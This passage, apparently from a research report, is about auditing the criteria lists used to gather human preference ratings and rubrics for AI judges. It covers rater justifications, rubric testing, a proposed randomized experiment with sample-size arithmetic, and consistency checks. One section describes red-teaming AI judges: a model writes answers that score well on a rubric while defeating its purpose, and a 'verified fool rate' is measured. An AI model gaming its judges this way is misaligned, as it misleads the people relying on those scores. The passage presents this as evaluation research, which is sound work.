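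Movva and colleagues later compared the two methods, using each one's top ten features from each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, also missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. It tended to produce broad principles, such as answering directly and specifically, while the newer method found narrower patterns, so an auditor might reasonably use both.

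In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) started from a list of seven groups of values drawn from the philosophical literature, including knowledge, civility, empathy and justice. They labelled 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right in 84% of the 500 cases that people checked.

Knowledge was the main value in 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of each. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresents values such as justice and well-being, but shares this similar don't show which values raters preferred. They mostly reflect what people were talking about. The shares were almost bound to match because the two versions of a conversation differ only in the last answer, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation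 it would stop before reaching that answer. An audit that uses a preset list of values also can't detect values missing from that list.

### What raters' written reasons show

Reading what raters wrote is a more direct way to find out what a list misses. Wang and colleagues did a simple version of this with the short justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference. For each of the five attributes on the form, they counted the justifications that contained at least one related keyword, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness and "confusing" or "bulleted" for coherence.

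Coherence came up in 49.5% of justifications, correctness in 49.4%, verbosity in 31.2%, helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. An auditor would want to know what share mentioned none of these attributes. From these figures, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 50.5%, because one justification can contain keywords for several attributes.

The keyword count misses many mentions of listed criteria, so even an exact figure would exaggerate the gaps in the list. Wang and colleagues describe the count as having high precision and low recall, meaning that a match is usually correct but many true cases go unmatched. They took the keywords from the 500 most common words. "It puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome", for example, is plainly about correctness but contains no keyword. Longer justifications are also more likely to contain a keyword. Those in the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset were more than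 twice as long, and 67.7% of them had a keyword for correctness. Its raters wrote more, so that figure doesn't show that they cared more about correctness.

An auditor could estimate how often justifications name considerations that aren't on the list by reading a sample. Suppose 30% of justifications contain no keyword for a listed criterion, and the auditor reads 200 of these and finds 20 that name an unlisted consideration. Then about 3% of all justifications name an unlisted consideration and contain no keyword. The auditor would also need to read some justifications that do contain keywords, since one like "accurate but condescending" contains both a keyword and an unlisted objection.

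These reasons are also weaker evidence because raters wrote them while using the form. The guidelines for coding tasks told raters to check whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of the justifications for those tasks mentioned verbosity, compared with 31.3% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think the guidelines probably caused the difference. If instructions shape the reasons people give, a low share of reasons outside the list may show only that raters learned the list.

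### Testing a rubric as a measuring instrument

When an AI judge applies the list, an auditor can also experiment on the list itself. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give an example in which a rubric asks for answers that are helpful, factual and clear. A shop accepts returns for 30 days, a fluent answer promises the customer 60, and the judge gives it a high score. The answer is wrong, but the rubric is also at fault because it didn't lead the judge to notice. The researchers propose four kinds of measure:

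- **Structure.** Three AI models check whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, is concrete, has a clear scope and concerns something visible in the conversation. HealthBench's two-part neck criterion might fail the first check.
- **Reliability.** Do different judges agree, does one judge repeat its own verdicts, and do the scores survive a rewording of the criterion?
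- **Preference fit.** Does a judge with the rubric pick the answers that people picked? The researchers also measure how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how many independent qualities the scores contain.
- **Robustness.** One AI model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. The judge scores them, and a separate model decides which of the high scorers are cheating. The share of attempts that succeed is the "verified fool rate".

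Roy and colleagues used these measures to compare rubrics from six methods on four datasets. The methods include Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AgentEval, and their own, which extracts 20 criteria from pairs of answers. They also tried two ways to repair the rubrics. The first keeps only the criteria on which the answers people chose usually score higher. The second rewrites criteria to block the tricks that fooled the judge, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward.

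| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges (1 is perfect) | Verified fool rate | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, criteria selected by preference | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, criteria rewritten against tricks | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

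No rubric ranked first on every measure. Judges using the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI agreed well, but those principles were the easiest to exploit, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that a rubric is sound. The fool rates are rough estimates, because a majority of three people agreed with the verifying model only 72.7% of the time when it called an answer an exploit, and a stronger attacker might find exploits that this one missed.

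Only preference fit is very relevant to missing criteria, and it is a crude test. Very different rubrics all predicted between 65% and 69% of choices. The remaining third could reflect omitted criteria, careless votes, near-ties or mistakes by the judge, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. On data like LMArena's, selecting criteria by preference might even create an omission by removing a criterion that rewards refusing dangerous requests. Roy and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't suit safety rules that ought to override preferences. They also leave the effects of their rubrics on training to future work.

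An auditor could also compare verdicts with and without the rubric and recalculate them under all permitted weights, as described in earlier sections.

### A proposed audit of the form

If everyone in the data used the same form, none of these methods can isolate its effect, and an experiment is needed. The procedure proposed below is not an established method, but researchers have tried parts of it separately. CH-Wang and colleagues built their checkboxes from open comments, survey researchers routinely randomise questions, and Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from different layouts. How well the parts would work together is unknown.

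1. **Collect reasons before anyone sees the list.** Recruit people who have never used the form. Ask them to choose between two answers and explain why, then warn them that most people overlook something and ask again. Include pairs that differ in tone, in pressure on the user and in effects on other people, since nobody can object to a difference that isn't there.
2. **Sort the reasons.** Two people independently match each reason to a criterion or mark it as off the list, and then compare their decisions. They should settle beforehand what to do with catch-all criteria such as "overall helpfulness".
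3. **Randomly assign new raters to three versions of the form.** Version A has the current list. Version B adds the most common off-list considerations. Version C has no list. Everyone judges the same answers, makes an overall choice and writes down what mattered.
4. **Train a reward model on each version.** Use the same starting model, the same number of ratings and the developer's usual way of turning the form into a reward. For version C, only the overall choices are available. Train a second model on ratings from a separate group that also used version A.
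5. **Compare the answers that the models favour.** Give every model the same new questions, with perhaps 16 answers to each, and record which answer it ranks first. Where the models for A and B disagree, ask fresh raters, who have seen no list, to choose between their two favourites.

The rule about catch-alls in step 2 can change the result considerably. Suppose 400 people give 1,000 reasons, of which 780 match a specific criterion, 120 fit only under "overall helpfulness" and 100 fit nowhere. The off-list share is 10% if the catch-all counts as coverage and 22% if it doesn't. An auditor should report both figures, along with how many people gave each reason, because one rater can supply dozens of reasons.

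The second model for version A in step 4 shows how much disagreement arises by chance. If the models for A and B rank different answers first on 20% of questions, and the two models for version A do so on 12%, the list probably accounts for only about 8 of those 20 percentage points.

### How many raters it takes

Suppose that 15% of the people using version C, without a list, mention condescension, and that the current list in version A lowers this to 10%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of raters per version is

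n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two shares would vary by chance. Because the difference is squared, small effects take many more raters to detect. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 raters per version, while telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. An auditor who tests ten considerations at once also needs a stricter standard, because otherwise one of them may well appear to matter by chance. Dividing the 5% risk among the ten raises the number of raters needed to tell 10% from 15% to about 1,160 per version.

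These figures assume that the raters are independent and that each gives only one judgement. Someone who minds condescension in one answer will probably mind it in the next, so 20 judgements from one person give much less information than one judgement from each of 20 people. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the auditor must multiply the number of judgements by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. She would then need about 4,600 judgements per version, or 230 people judging 20 pairs each.

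Collecting more judgements from the same few people can't make up for a small group. If one person's judgements have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, they never count as more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, independent judgements, however many that person makes. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If it had split them between two versions, each group of 20 would have provided the equivalent of at most 67 independent judgements. NVIDIA's pool of more than 6,400 people would have been ample.

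### What would count against the list

The auditor should decide this before collecting any data, since almost any result can look reassuring afterwards. Four results would count against the current list:

- Many people independently give the same off-list reason in step 1. The threshold is a judgement, but 10% of raters would be hard to dismiss.
- Fewer people mention that consideration with version A than with version C, which would suggest that the list draws attention away from it.
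- The models for A and B disagree clearly more often than the two models for version A.
- Fresh raters prefer the answers favoured by the model for B.

The last result is the most important because it connects the omission to worse answers. A missing criterion may come up often in people's comments and still make no difference to training. For example, condescending answers may also tend to be incomplete and lose for that reason. The omission then does little harm, at least until training changes which faults occur together.

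The audit could also show that the list helps. Raters with version A might mention more considerations than raters with version C, as we would expect given that the business students forgot half of their own objectives. Or fresh raters might prefer the version A model's favourites, perhaps because the extra items in B distracted people from factual errors. But finding no difference in a small study wouldn't show that the list is harmless, because with 100 raters per version, the auditor would probably miss a drop from 15% to 10%.

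Fresh raters can be wrong, as the LMArena refusals show. They may also prefer an answer for its length, so the auditor should check whether the answers one model ranks highest are simply longer. If the missing consideration concerns people outside the conversation, such as the neighbour with the tree, the raters may overlook it for the same reason the list's author did.

### Why consistent raters don't prove a list complete

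Many developers already check their raters, but mostly for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four such checks. Three test whether a rater gives the same score when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded, and when the items are reordered. The fourth tests whether the rater takes a consistent position across items that involve the same value.

Raters often score nearly identical material inconsistently. In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

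These inconsistencies don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's rule for excluding raters can therefore change the labels as much as changing the criteria might.

It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who see harm in almost everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

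Consistency checks can't reveal an omitted criterion, because they only compare a rater's recorded answers with one another. If the form has no item for tone, a careful rater will give the condescending bread answer three fives today and three fives next month. She passes the check, but the form never records her objection to the tone. Excluding erratic raters would make the data look cleaner without recovering that objection.

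Such checks would be more useful if the form asked for an overall choice as well as the scores, and showed some pairs twice. Suppose a rater gives two answers identical scores both times but chooses the civil one both times. Her choice is stable and her scores don't explain it, so either the scales are too coarse or something off the list matters to her. A follow-up question about those pairs could show which. Such a question would also help explain the choices of the NVIDIA raters who consistently preferred one of two answers with equal helpfulness scores.

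### What outsiders can check

Only the developer, or someone working with it, can run the full experiment. What anyone else can do depends on what the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Names of the criteria | Which topics have an item of their own |
| Full instructions to raters | How the developer defines each criterion and tells raters to settle conflicts |
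| Answers, scores and overall choices | Which unlisted qualities predict choices, and how often choices depart from scores |
| Written reasons | How many reasons fall outside the list |
| Use of each answer in training | Whether a criterion could have affected the model |
| Criteria considered and dropped | Whether the reasons for leaving them out are convincing |

HelpSteer3-Preference is fairly open by this standard. NVIDIA released the data under a licence that permits commercial use, and Wang and colleagues print the raters' guidelines. Besides following the rule on replies in the wrong language, raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seem tied, ignore small grammatical errors unless the answers otherwise look equal, and weigh mistakes by importance instead of counting them. For example, if the question is who won football's Euro 2024, an answer that correctly names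 Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right.

The rule about ties shows why anyone auditing the data needs to see the raters' instructions. A method like Movva and colleagues' might find that raters favour short answers, other things being equal. Without the guidelines, an outsider would attribute that preference entirely to the raters, though it would come partly from NVIDIA's instructions.

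The forms that researchers publish may also differ from those behind commercial chatbots. Lambert writes that cutting-edge research on training is often hidden within large technology companies. An auditor who knows how contractors rated InstructGPT in 2022 can therefore infer little about how a current product gets its feedback.

A useful record of a list would let a stranger see what the developer decided and challenge it. Besides the criteria and their full definitions, it would state:

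- who wrote the list, when, and from what sources
- which criteria the authors considered and left out, with their reasons
- what raters saw first, and whether they could answer outside the list
- how often they did so, and what happened to those answers
- which scores entered training, and with what weights
- what share of open reasons fell outside the list, with the number and background of the people asked
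- what changed between versions, and why

An entry for the bread form might record that 9% of pilot raters objected to condescension, that the authors left it off the list because they expected it to be rare, and that they will reconsider if more than 2% of comments mention it.

Publishing raters' comments can reveal who wrote them, so a developer may have to release counts and edited examples instead. Publishing detailed criteria also helps people who want to game an evaluation. Roy and colleagues found that their rubric was easier to exploit than some vaguer ones, and suggest that its specific wording gave the attacker a precise target. To limit this, a developer could publish the criteria and their definitions but withhold the exact text its AI judge receives. Outsiders could still argue about what the list omits, but they couldn't test how the judge applies it.
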